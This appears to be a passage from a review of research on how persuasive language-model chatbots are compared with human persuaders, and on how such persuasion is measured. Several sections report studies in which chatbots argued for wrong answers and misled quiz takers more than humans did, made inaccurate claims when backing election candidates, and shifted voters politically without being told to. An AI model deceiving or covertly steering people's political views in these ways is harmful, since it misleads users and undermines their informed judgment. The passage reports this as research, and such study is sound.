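A simpler method is to show people a message and ask whether it convinced them, or would convince others. This measures perceived persuasiveness and needs neither a first rating nor a control group. Studies of language models have used it alongside measures of actual change in view. Two of the twelve estimates that Hölbling and colleagues pooled came from ratings of how effective vaccination messages seemed, although the team preferred measures closer to real changes in belief or behaviour when a study offered them.

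People who find a message convincing tend to hold attitudes closer to it. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, reports a correlation of 0.41 after correcting for noise in the measures. Part of this correlation may arise because people who already agree with a message are likely to call it convincing.

A campaign or a developer usually wants to know which of two messages or chatbots persuades more. Critics have pointed out that the correlation can't show this, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* sums up the dispute. In this invented example, four tenants talk to chatbot A and four to chatbot B.

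| | How convincing they found it (0–100) | Average | How far it moved them (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 8 |
| Chatbot B | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 55 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 10 |

Across all eight tenants, the two measures correlate at 0.80, but chatbot A seems more convincing while chatbot B changes people's views more. Perhaps B is blunt, and its users rate it lower for that but still absorb what it tells them. When critics examined 151 real pairs of messages, perceived effectiveness identified the better message in only 58% of cases, which isn't reliably better than chance.

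The best evidence that ratings of a message predict its effect comes from Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. They randomly assigned 1,514 US adolescents to watch anti-vaping advertisements or control videos over three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings at the first visit and left viewers less susceptible to vaping at the last one, and the early ratings predicted the later susceptibility. So ratings can be used to distinguish a real campaign from control videos, but that is much easier than ranking two competent campaigns, or two chatbots that both argue fluently.

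Asking people whether a conversation changed their mind has a similar weakness. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, about 44% of the participants who discussed a policy with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their mind. They can report what they noticed, but not what they would have answered if they had chatted about travel instead.

### Telling researchers what they want to hear

A measured change may also reflect a demand effect, in which participants guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. The active control does little to prevent this, because tenants who have just read ten arguments for contesting can easily guess which way their views are expected to change, while tenants who chatted about holidays cannot.

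Researchers can hide the key question among others or ask it in what looks like a separate survey. They can also estimate how much participants change their answers to please them by telling a random half which result they expect. If the two halves answer similarly, participants probably aren't trying very hard to please. But this test fails if the other half had already guessed the expected result, because the answers could then be similar even if both halves were trying to please.

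Another check is to ask people again much later, when they have less reason to please anybody. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or politeness can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a reasonable defence of the part that lasted, but in their own follow-up, five to ten months later, about a seventh of the AI's original effect remained. The rest may have been real persuasion that faded, or it may have included some politeness, and we can't determine which from a follow-up.

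### People who drop out

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ later. If a pushy chatbot annoys the tenants who most dislike conflict, and they quit the study before the second rating, the remaining tenants will look more willing to contest even if nobody has changed their mind.

Economists often handle unequal dropout by calculating Lee bounds, which show how small or large the effect could be depending on who left. Suppose that 475 of the 500 control tenants finish but only 450 of the 500 treated tenants do. The control group then contains about 25 people who would have quit if they had used the persuasive chatbot. Nobody knows which 25, so the researcher estimates the effect twice, once without the 25 highest scores in the control group and once without the 25 lowest.

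Suppose the control group's average is 52, its 25 lowest ratings average 5 and its 25 highest average 98. Without the 25 lowest ratings, the control average becomes (475 × 52 − 25 × 5) / 450 = 54.6. Without the 25 highest, it becomes 49.4. The treated average is 62, so the effect is between 7.4 and 12.6 points, before allowing for chance. Both bounds are above zero, so the conclusion still holds. If 100 treated tenants had left instead of 50, the bounds would be much further apart.

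The method assumes that the persuasive chatbot can make people quit but never keeps anyone who would have quit a chat about holidays. It also gives estimates only for people who would have finished in either group, which excludes those who quit because of the persuasive chatbot.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' four studies, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after meeting their partner but before giving a final answer. In the first two studies, fewer left after talking to an AI, whether or not it was trying to persuade them, than after talking to a human persuader. The bounds on the difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders stayed above zero, so dropout is unlikely to explain that difference.

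### Views with no room to move

A tenant who rates their willingness to contest at 100 before a conversation can't give a higher rating afterwards, even if they have become more willing. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues asked registered US voters to discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with a chatbot that tended to favour Joe Biden. The voters divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump before and after the conversation. Biden's supporters gave him 93.1 points on average both times. Many said the conversation had strengthened their view, but their scores couldn't rise because they had already given him all 100 points.

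Trump's supporters raised Biden's share from 8.1 to 10.6 points, while Biden's supporters barely changed it. Some of the increase could have been chance, since people who start near zero have little room to move down. But chance alone should also have lowered Biden's share among his own supporters by a similar amount.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, with 1,968 participants and GPT-4. The asymmetry in the title may reflect how persuasion works, but a similar one would appear on any scale where most people start near the top, even if chatbots were equally good at strengthening and weakening attitudes.

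A team can reduce the problem by choosing issues on which few people hold extreme views, or by reporting effects separately for people who start low and high. Neither method fully distinguishes people who have little room to move further on the scale from people who are unwilling to change their view. Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller AI advantage among participants who already leaned towards the stance, but could say only that limited room "may partly" explain it.

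### Knowing that the partner is an AI

People may discount an argument because a machine made it, or give it extra weight because they think machines are impartial. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. This suits a comparison between the two, but most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, so the measured effect might not hold for them.

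So far, the label seems to affect persuasion less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered trust but didn't measurably change people's views of their own conduct. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

General attitudes to AI may matter more. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, people who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while those the team classed as not trusting AI moved 1.0 point. One participant wrote, "I don't trust a robot about politics". The team doesn't report a test of this difference, and the groups may also differ in age, politics and other ways.

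Hölbling and colleagues describe a theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or interpret it differently. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which a random share of participants saw a general warning before they talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views. In one of the studies, a third group also learned that particular chatbot's aim. The paper concludes that such a warning offers some protection. Experiments without any warning may therefore overstate how much a chatbot would persuade people who expect it to try. However, a warning also tells participants what the study is about, and some may keep their first answer because they think a sensible person would.

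### Paid attention

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments pay people to receive the message and then measure whether they accept it.

Suppose the chatbot that argues for contesting shifts the views of tenants paid to talk to it by an average of 10 points. A tenants' union then sends a link to the chatbot to every tenant in the city, and 3% open it and have a conversation. If they react as the paid participants did, the average effect across everyone who got the link is 0.3 points. They may well react differently, since tenants who click on such a link probably agree with the union already. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of Chen and colleagues' work estimates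 that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but finds that traditional methods are easier to scale up.

Payment may not be the only thing that keeps people talking. Hewitt and colleagues' participants had to send two messages but sent 6.6 on average, and 72% called the conversation enjoyable. Still, they had already agreed to take part in a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that conversations like theirs, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce without paying people. A fairer estimate would come from offering an unpaid conversation to a random part of the public, then surveying both the people who were offered it, including those who ignored the offer, and those who weren't. Detecting an effect as small as 0.3 points this way would take a very large sample.

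### Voters in three elections

Elections are a demanding test of persuasion because many voters have made up their minds and have heard most of the arguments. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments on voters in *Nature* in December 2025. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that they ran the experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and instructed chatbots to argue for one of the two leading candidates.

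More than 2,000 people took part in a US study of chatbot persuasion. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less in all three countries studied.

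A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still prefers Trump by a wide margin. The 3.9-point shift also comes from the voters with the most room to move towards Harris, so the average over the whole electorate could be smaller. The shift is still notable for six minutes of text about two of the most famous people in the country.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have biased the result in either direction. Some may have resisted because they expected the attempt, and others may have changed their views because they could tell which answer would count as a success.

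The Spokesman-Review reports that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. In a commentary, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai describe this as a risk of "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

The finding depends on an AI fact-checking tool, which might have its own political slant. This concern has some basis, because when Potter and colleagues tried using language models to score which candidate a text favoured, GPT-4 often got the direction wrong, though Claude 3 did much better.

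### Persuasion without instruction

In most of these experiments, the chatbot had instructions to change people's minds. Hölbling and colleagues define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence others. The broader definition used here doesn't require intent, so it also covers ordinary use, in which people ask about politics and nobody has told the chatbot which side to argue.

In an early study of this kind by Potter and colleagues, 695 of 935 voters exchanged five rounds of messages with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, all now several generations old. The team asked the models to discuss the candidates' policies but not to persuade anyone. All three leaned towards Biden, even when talking to Trump's supporters, and the voters' average share for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, the effects were 1.7 points for Claude 3, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 2.3 for GPT-4,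 each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 points.

Potter and colleagues give more prominence to a larger number, the growth in Biden's lead among these voters from 0.7% to 4.6%. They counted everyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided participant who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. The figures also compare the same people before and after, without the control group. The researchers describe the control group as additional data and show that its members resembled the other participants. If they recruited the control group separately, that resemblance is a weaker guarantee that the groups were comparable than random assignment would be.

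Later experiments found similar results. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) report in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, along with *Hidden Persuaders*, as evidence that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. In *The AI's Poker Face*, a voice model that wasn't instructed to persuade moved opinions about as far as one that argued for one of two opposing sides, but less than half as far as one that argued for the other. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that even a written summary of a historical event can have some influence.

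It is less clear whether an instruction to persuade adds much. Hewitt and colleagues found smaller shifts than earlier studies in which researchers told models to persuade, but the issues and models also differed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports experiments that varied only the instructions. People who used a model told to be persuasive or sycophantic formed the same beliefs as people who used a standard model. They were looking up facts about issues in a British election. An instruction to persuade may make little difference when people look up facts, but a good deal of difference when they talk through their opinions.

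Without an instruction, the researcher also has to decide which direction of change to measure. If a chatbot makes half the tenants 10 points keener on contesting and the other half 10 points less keen, the average effect is zero, although every tenant's view has changed. Potter and colleagues measured movement towards one candidate, and Aldahoul and Ibrahim measured movement towards the model's position. Neither measure would detect a chatbot that pushed all its users further in the direction they already leaned.

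Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change of view on each of their 65 proposals with the change in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. The two were positively related for questions about US politics (p = 0.02) and about AI (p = 0.01), but the team found no such relation among people who had talked about travel. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the chatbots' influence was broadly beneficial.

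The result is evidence against the idea that the chatbots simply pushed people towards a hidden agenda, but it doesn't show that the influence was good. A chatbot could move people in the same direction as a citizens' debate by flattering them or inventing a statistic, and the team accepts that similar outcomes don't imply a similar process. The outcomes also differed in one way, as deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, while the conversations with chatbots left it about the same.

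## Language models against human persuaders

Whether a language model is "more persuasive than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with and whether they persuade in text or in person. Suppose a tenants' union wants to convince hesitant tenants to contest their rent increases. It could ask any member with ten minutes to spare, offer a member a bonus for each tenant who files, or hire a professional persuader and give her a week to prepare. Any of them could write to the tenants or visit them at home. A chatbot might outperform the volunteer but not the professional, or outperform the professional in text but not in person.

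The earlier experiments mostly used people like the volunteer because online workers are cheap and easy to recruit. Researchers have since offered human persuaders bonuses, trained them, and recruited people with years of experience.

### Ordinary people in timed debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the US debate either one another or GPT-4. They recruited participants between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each participant got a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a randomly chosen side. Each debate allowed four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education,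 employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
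| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of the people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent. The odds of agreement would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Odds 81% higher would be 0.45, a chance of about 31%. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data had an advantage of 0.36 points on the scale from 1 to 5.

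The paper's best-known figure is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This figure is calculated from the same estimate (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644) and excludes ties, in which the two were equally persuasive. Ties are probably common because there were only five possible answers, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 won 64% of its debates.

The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 had used the personal data effectively. But in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that they had made a calculation error. When they compared GPT-4 with and without the data directly, the data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128% (p = 0.07, not the 0.04 first published). The data may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. Only the version with the data clearly beat the humans, but one version can pass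 a statistical threshold and the other miss it even if the two differ little.

The experiment also favored GPT-4 in some ways. Participants earned their fee for finishing the debate, whether or not they persuaded anyone. They had only a few minutes to type, and those who could see personal data got no extra time to use it. Many had to defend a position they didn't hold. This may not matter much, because GPT-4 with personal data kept its advantage when the team looked only at opponents who argued for what they already believed, though the interval then ran from +6% to +367%. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, so the humans wrote more than it did.

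About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, while those who debated a person guessed correctly 52% of the time, no better than chance. So GPT-4's advantage didn't come from passing for a human. People who thought they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they had faced a person. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have assumed that a good argument came from an AI. Adjusting for what people believed about their opponent reduced GPT-4's advantage with personal data only from 81% to 70%.

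### Persuaders with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Each question had two options and came from one of three sets, which the team labelled trivia, illusion and forecasting. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted with either Claude or one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. For each question, a computer randomly chose whether the persuader would argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

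| The persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6) |

These percentages measure compliance rather than persuasion, because they include quiz takers who would have chosen the same option anyway. The people who worked alone, who serve as the baseline, got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with that baseline, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points when Claude did the persuading and 7.8 points when a human did. Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points with Claude and 7.8 points with a human.

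The sizes of these gains are a little uncertain. Each question had only two options, so the share of people who followed a truthful persuader should equal the share who answered correctly. But with Claude as the persuader, the paper reports that 88.6% followed it and 82.4% answered correctly. The team evidently scored the two measures somewhat differently.

Claude's larger effect in deception may partly reflect the high baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not necessarily show that Claude is better at misleading people than at informing them. A group that is right 70% of the time can gain only 30 percentage points but can lose 70. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible gain when it argued for the correct answer and 22% of the possible loss when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders achieved 26% and 11%. Relative to the possible change, both were more persuasive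 when arguing for the correct answer, and Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both cases.

Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, while its success with correct answers didn't clearly change. Human persuaders did about as well at the end as at the start.

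One possible reason is that people became warier of Claude after noticing it argue for a wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The corresponding figures for human persuaders were 59.1% and 60.0%, which suggests that these quiz takers weren't simply more knowledgeable or sceptical than others, since they would then have followed humans less too. The team explored this pattern after the fact, so it needs a separate test. If it holds up, experiments with a single conversation will overstate how long a deceptive chatbot stays more persuasive than a deceptive person.

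A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, gave weaker results. It had no human persuaders, so the team compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment. On the types of question used in both experiments, people followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and the human persuaders 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers, which people accepted 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders. Quiz takers were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the comparison.

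A quiz also differs from most situations where people worry about persuasion, because people rarely have long-held views on trivia questions and lose little by changing their minds. Paying people to persuade removes one weakness of the earlier debates, but the persuaders were still ordinary people with no training, and they had probably never considered the questions they wrote about.

### Pooling the experiments

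An early meta-analysis by Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that the analysis found AI and human communicators equally able to influence perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI less effective at changing what people intended to do. The analysis appeared in 2023, so it provides little evidence about chatbots built on large language models.

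Hölbling and colleagues pooled only direct comparisons between language models and people, and found seven studies with 17,422 participants. Their twelve estimates include both of Salvi and colleagues' comparisons with GPT-4 and the quiz with Claude. To put them on a common scale, they used Hedges' *g*, a version of the standardised effect with a small correction for sample size:

*g* = (average with AI − average with humans) / *s* × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)).

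Here *s* is the standard deviation within the two groups and *N* is the total number of participants. If people average 61 after talking to an AI and 60 after talking to a person, with a standard deviation of 25, the fraction is 0.04. The correction matters only in very small studies. With 300 participants, it multiplies the fraction by 0.997.

The pooled estimate was *g* = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, that is an AI advantage of half a point. This result might suggest that AI and human persuaders are equally good, but it is an average of studies that disagree. Hölbling and colleagues measured the disagreement with a statistic called *I*², which can be written as

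*I*² = τ² / (τ² + *v*).

In this formula, *v* is the variance due to sampling error in a typical study's estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. An *I*² of 0 would mean that the results differ only by chance. Here it was 76%, so the variance of the true effects was about three times the variance due to sampling error.

*I*² rises with the size and precision of the studies, so a high value doesn't show how large the differences are. If the twelve estimates counted about equally, a rough calculation from the confidence interval gives the true effects a standard deviation of about 0.11. A new comparison of the same general kind could then plausibly give a *g* anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25, or from 5 points in favour of the humans to 6 points in favour of the AI on the scale from 0 to 100. For someone choosing between a chatbot and a volunteer, this range is more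 informative than the average of half a point.

The next step is to find out why AI did well in some studies and badly in others. Seven of the twelve estimates come from single written messages rather than conversations. In Bai, Voelkel and colleagues' *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), for example, people read one message about a policy such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, and messages by language models changed attitudes about as much as messages by laypeople. A model that writes only one message can't answer the reader's objections, and answering them could be one of its main strengths.

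Hölbling and colleagues tested whether conversations favoured AI over human persuaders more than single messages did, and whether the language model or the subject mattered. None of these factors made a clear difference alone. When the team combined them in one statistical model, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 lower in single messages than in conversations, and the factors together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies.

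This second result shouldn't carry much weight. The statistical model estimates six numbers from only twelve data points, so it could fit almost any pattern. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 when other factors are equal, which is hard to believe. The team warns that the model may fit chance features of these studies.

The meta-analysis is also out of date, which affects its conclusion. Its search ended on 22 May 2025. Five of the twelve estimates concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the earliest ones slightly favoured humans and the later ones moved the average to around zero. The later studies also used more conversations, so the trend could reflect either better models or a change in how researchers used them. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes a system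 for automating meta-analysis, uses a collection that includes some of the same experiments, among them a one-on-one debate, a persuasive quiz and early AI propaganda. Pooling these experiments again can't show how later models compare with people, let alone experts.

### Champions and professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger human persuaders. In three studies between October 2025 and spring 2026, people tried to persuade others in text conversations to adopt one of ten stances on British policy. A computer randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat on a neutral subject. The team recruited four groups of human persuaders and later coached one of the groups.

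| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points on a scale from 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Prolific users | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each (median); a week to prepare | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters; about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
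| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters who also practised with a coaching tool | 4.1 |

The experts had a financial incentive to try hard, since they could win bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The debaters had been able to choose and research their issues. Before the first study, they practised with real participants for about an hour and a half, but got no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The tournament winners had learned only whether they had reached the next round.

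All the groups changed people's views. The canvassers, for instance, moved participants 6.9 points further than the control chat did (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5). The AI moved participants 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). In the first two studies, the AI moved participants an average of 13.9 points.

Expertise helped less than one might expect. Champion debaters trailed the AI by 4.6 points, and random laypeople trailed it by 3.6 points more. That 3.6-point difference is roughly how much the debaters gained from their talent, training and preparation, and it is smaller than the gap that remained. The canvassers, who persuade people for a living, did about as well as amateurs who had won an online tournament.

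### Whether some individuals beat the AI

Because an average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, the team estimated an effect for each individual. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. They represent fewer than 318 people because the coached debaters appear twice, before and after coaching. The team left the canvassers out of these estimates but reports that including them didn't change the conclusions.

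Each person's raw average is too noisy to compare directly with the AI's. The 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations in the first study, or about 18 each. If the unexplained spread of participants' final ratings is 15 points, as in the earlier example about tenants, luck alone gives an average over 18 conversations a standard error of about 3.5 points. Some debaters would therefore look much better or worse than they are. The team used a random-effects model, which separates lasting differences between persuaders from luck.

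Lasting differences between persuaders in the same group were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in their true effects. The statistical model detected no lasting differences among the elite debaters, so the team used the 0.7 points from all the groups together as a cautious substitute. In the analysis of the first study alone, the AI led the average debater by 6 points, so a debater would have to be more than eight standard deviations above the average to match it.

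This is strong evidence against several of these debaters actually being as good as the AI. It is weaker evidence about rare talent, because the calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve, and a curve fitted to 56 people gives little information about how good a one-in-a-million persuader would be.

The small spread also makes the tournament's result harder to interpret. The selected laypeople did 2.6 points better than the random ones. If skill among ordinary people had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, even a tournament that selected exactly the best 5% would yield a group only about 1.4 points better than average. Either the spread among ordinary people is larger than the pooled figure, or the winners also benefited from practice and the chance of a prize.

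### Coaching the debaters

In the second study, the team gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. It was the first feedback the debaters had received on how persuasive they were.

The gap between the debaters and the AI was 6.0 points without coaching and 4.1 points with it, a reduction of 1.9 points, or almost a third. Both figures compare the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own study. The 4.6-point gap in the table compares the uncoached debaters with all the AI conversations in the three studies, so it is not directly comparable with the 4.1.

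Coaching may have narrowed the gap by less than the comparison suggests. The debaters were not randomly assigned to be coached, and the 43 of the original 56 who took part may have been the most motivated. The AI may also have been somewhat less persuasive in the second study, which would narrow the gap even if the debaters hadn't improved. A better test would give the tool to a random half of the debaters and compare both halves with the same AI.

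Whatever the exact benefit of coaching, the coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched only an AI that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length.

### What the AI side had in its favour

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a different selection in each study. Claude Opus 4.6 was most consistently the best performer, but the AI lead over humans doesn't depend on a single company's model. The lead is also much clearer than in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where GPT-4's persuasiveness without personal data couldn't be distinguished from a human's.

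Better models are one possible reason for this difference, but the experiments also differ in format, country and subject. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every model in these three studies to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier research. GPT-4 had only a sentence or two per stage. A fair test of whether models have become better persuaders would compare old and new ones in the same experiment with the same instructions.

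Because the chatbot was told to take a side, the result also applies better to a campaign that wants to replace its canvassers with chatbots than to everyday use, where chatbots are given no such instruction.

The new leads may be closer to the earlier average of zero than they look. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points, the lead over elite debaters would be a standardised difference of about 0.18, within the range consistent with the older studies, while the lead over random laypeople would be 0.33, outside that range. So the most surprising comparison is with ordinary people, whom the older models had roughly matched.

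### Winning a debate and changing a mind

Champion debaters may not be the best humans for this task, because they train to impress judges, who compare how well two sides argue. Suppose ten tenants listen to a debate on whether to contest a rent increase. All ten might agree that the speaker against contesting was better prepared and answered more objections, but still contest. She would win the debate by ten votes to none without persuading anyone. Another speaker could lose the debate but raise one fact about deadlines that makes three tenants file the same evening.

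Results from judged debates are therefore hard to compare with changes in people's views. Suppose raters judged 100 debates between a language model and human speakers, and the model won 51. Chance alone can shift such a figure by about 10 points in either direction, so the model could be modestly better or modestly worse than the humans. Even an exact tie over thousands of debates wouldn't contradict the leads that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the raters would be judging how well each side performed.

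Debating can also make people less open to persuasion. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had to argue for an assigned side, and on average they ended up closer to that side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data about them. Writing down the case for a position may have convinced them of it, or being contradicted may have made them more committed to it. Either way, an opponent could rank as more persuasive partly because it strengthened people's commitment to their side less. Hackenburg and colleagues' format avoids much of this problem because participants didn't have to defend an assigned side through several timed rounds.

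But their format has a weakness that debates don't, because participants heard only one side before giving their rating. In an election or a dispute over rents, both sides can speak, and both can use AI. If two equally persuasive chatbots argued for and against contesting, the tenants might end up roughly where they started, even if either chatbot alone could have moved them a long way. A 5-point lead over a human in separate conversations doesn't show what would happen if the AI and the human had to answer each other in front of the same person.

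### Where humans might do better

Some of the platform's rules may have held the human persuaders back. A ban on copying and pasting kept people from passing off AI-generated text as their own, but it also kept canvassers from using paragraphs they had prepared during their week with the issues. The human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to write each message while the other person waited. Someone who campaigns by text message could have a file of ready answers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the ban on pasting may have slowed the humans down. An experiment that let experts use their own prepared text would show how much of the gap is due to typing.

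Text is also an unfamiliar medium for some of the experts, since canvassers and competitive debaters do much of their work aloud. Earlier field experiments found that long conversations with canvassers could durably change voters' political attitudes. A face-to-face persuader can notice hesitation or make a joke at the right moment, and people may find it harder to break off the conversation. The text experiments can't show whether these advantages would make a 5-point difference. They also didn't include salespeople, negotiators or politicians, some of whom may have more relevant skills than debaters.

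The participants had volunteered for paid online research, and many took part several times. Repeat participants could have become used to the AI's style or learned what the study was about. However, the AI also outperformed the human persuaders in people's first sessions, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the team examined. All of these figures exclude people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger online.

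The ten stances were all about British policy, and many people know little about policy details, so new information can change their views. Voters know far more about presidential candidates, and in the US election experiment a chatbot moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards Harris. If the AI's whole effect is about 4 points, it can't beat a human persuader by 5 points unless the human moves people in the opposite direction. The gap between AI and expert persuaders is therefore likely to be smaller on subjects where people are hard to persuade.

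Finally, the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants. Much of the persuasion in people's lives comes from friends, relatives, doctors and colleagues, whose messages can be more convincing because of who sent them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that relationships can make text messages unusually effective. If Marta's neighbour wrote that she had contested the same landlord's increase and won, those two lines might persuade Marta more than a long exchange with a champion debater or a chatbot.

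## What gives language models their persuasive edge

A chatbot might persuade better than a champion debater because it knows more, sounds surer, adapts to the person it is talking to, or writes more. The best way to limit its influence depends on which of these explains its advantage. Privacy rules would weaken chatbots if they persuade by exploiting personal data, but a cap on the length of their replies would do more if they persuade by writing more.

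### What made models more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested several possible causes in three experiments, later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. The paper reports 76,977 participants, while Simon puts the number at more than 42,000. The larger figure is the sum of the three experiments, so it probably counts some people more than once.

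The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on a 0-to-100 scale, and how it affected the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 (GPT-4o), +3.6 (GPT-4.5) | – |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
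| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the draft reply most likely to persuade (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
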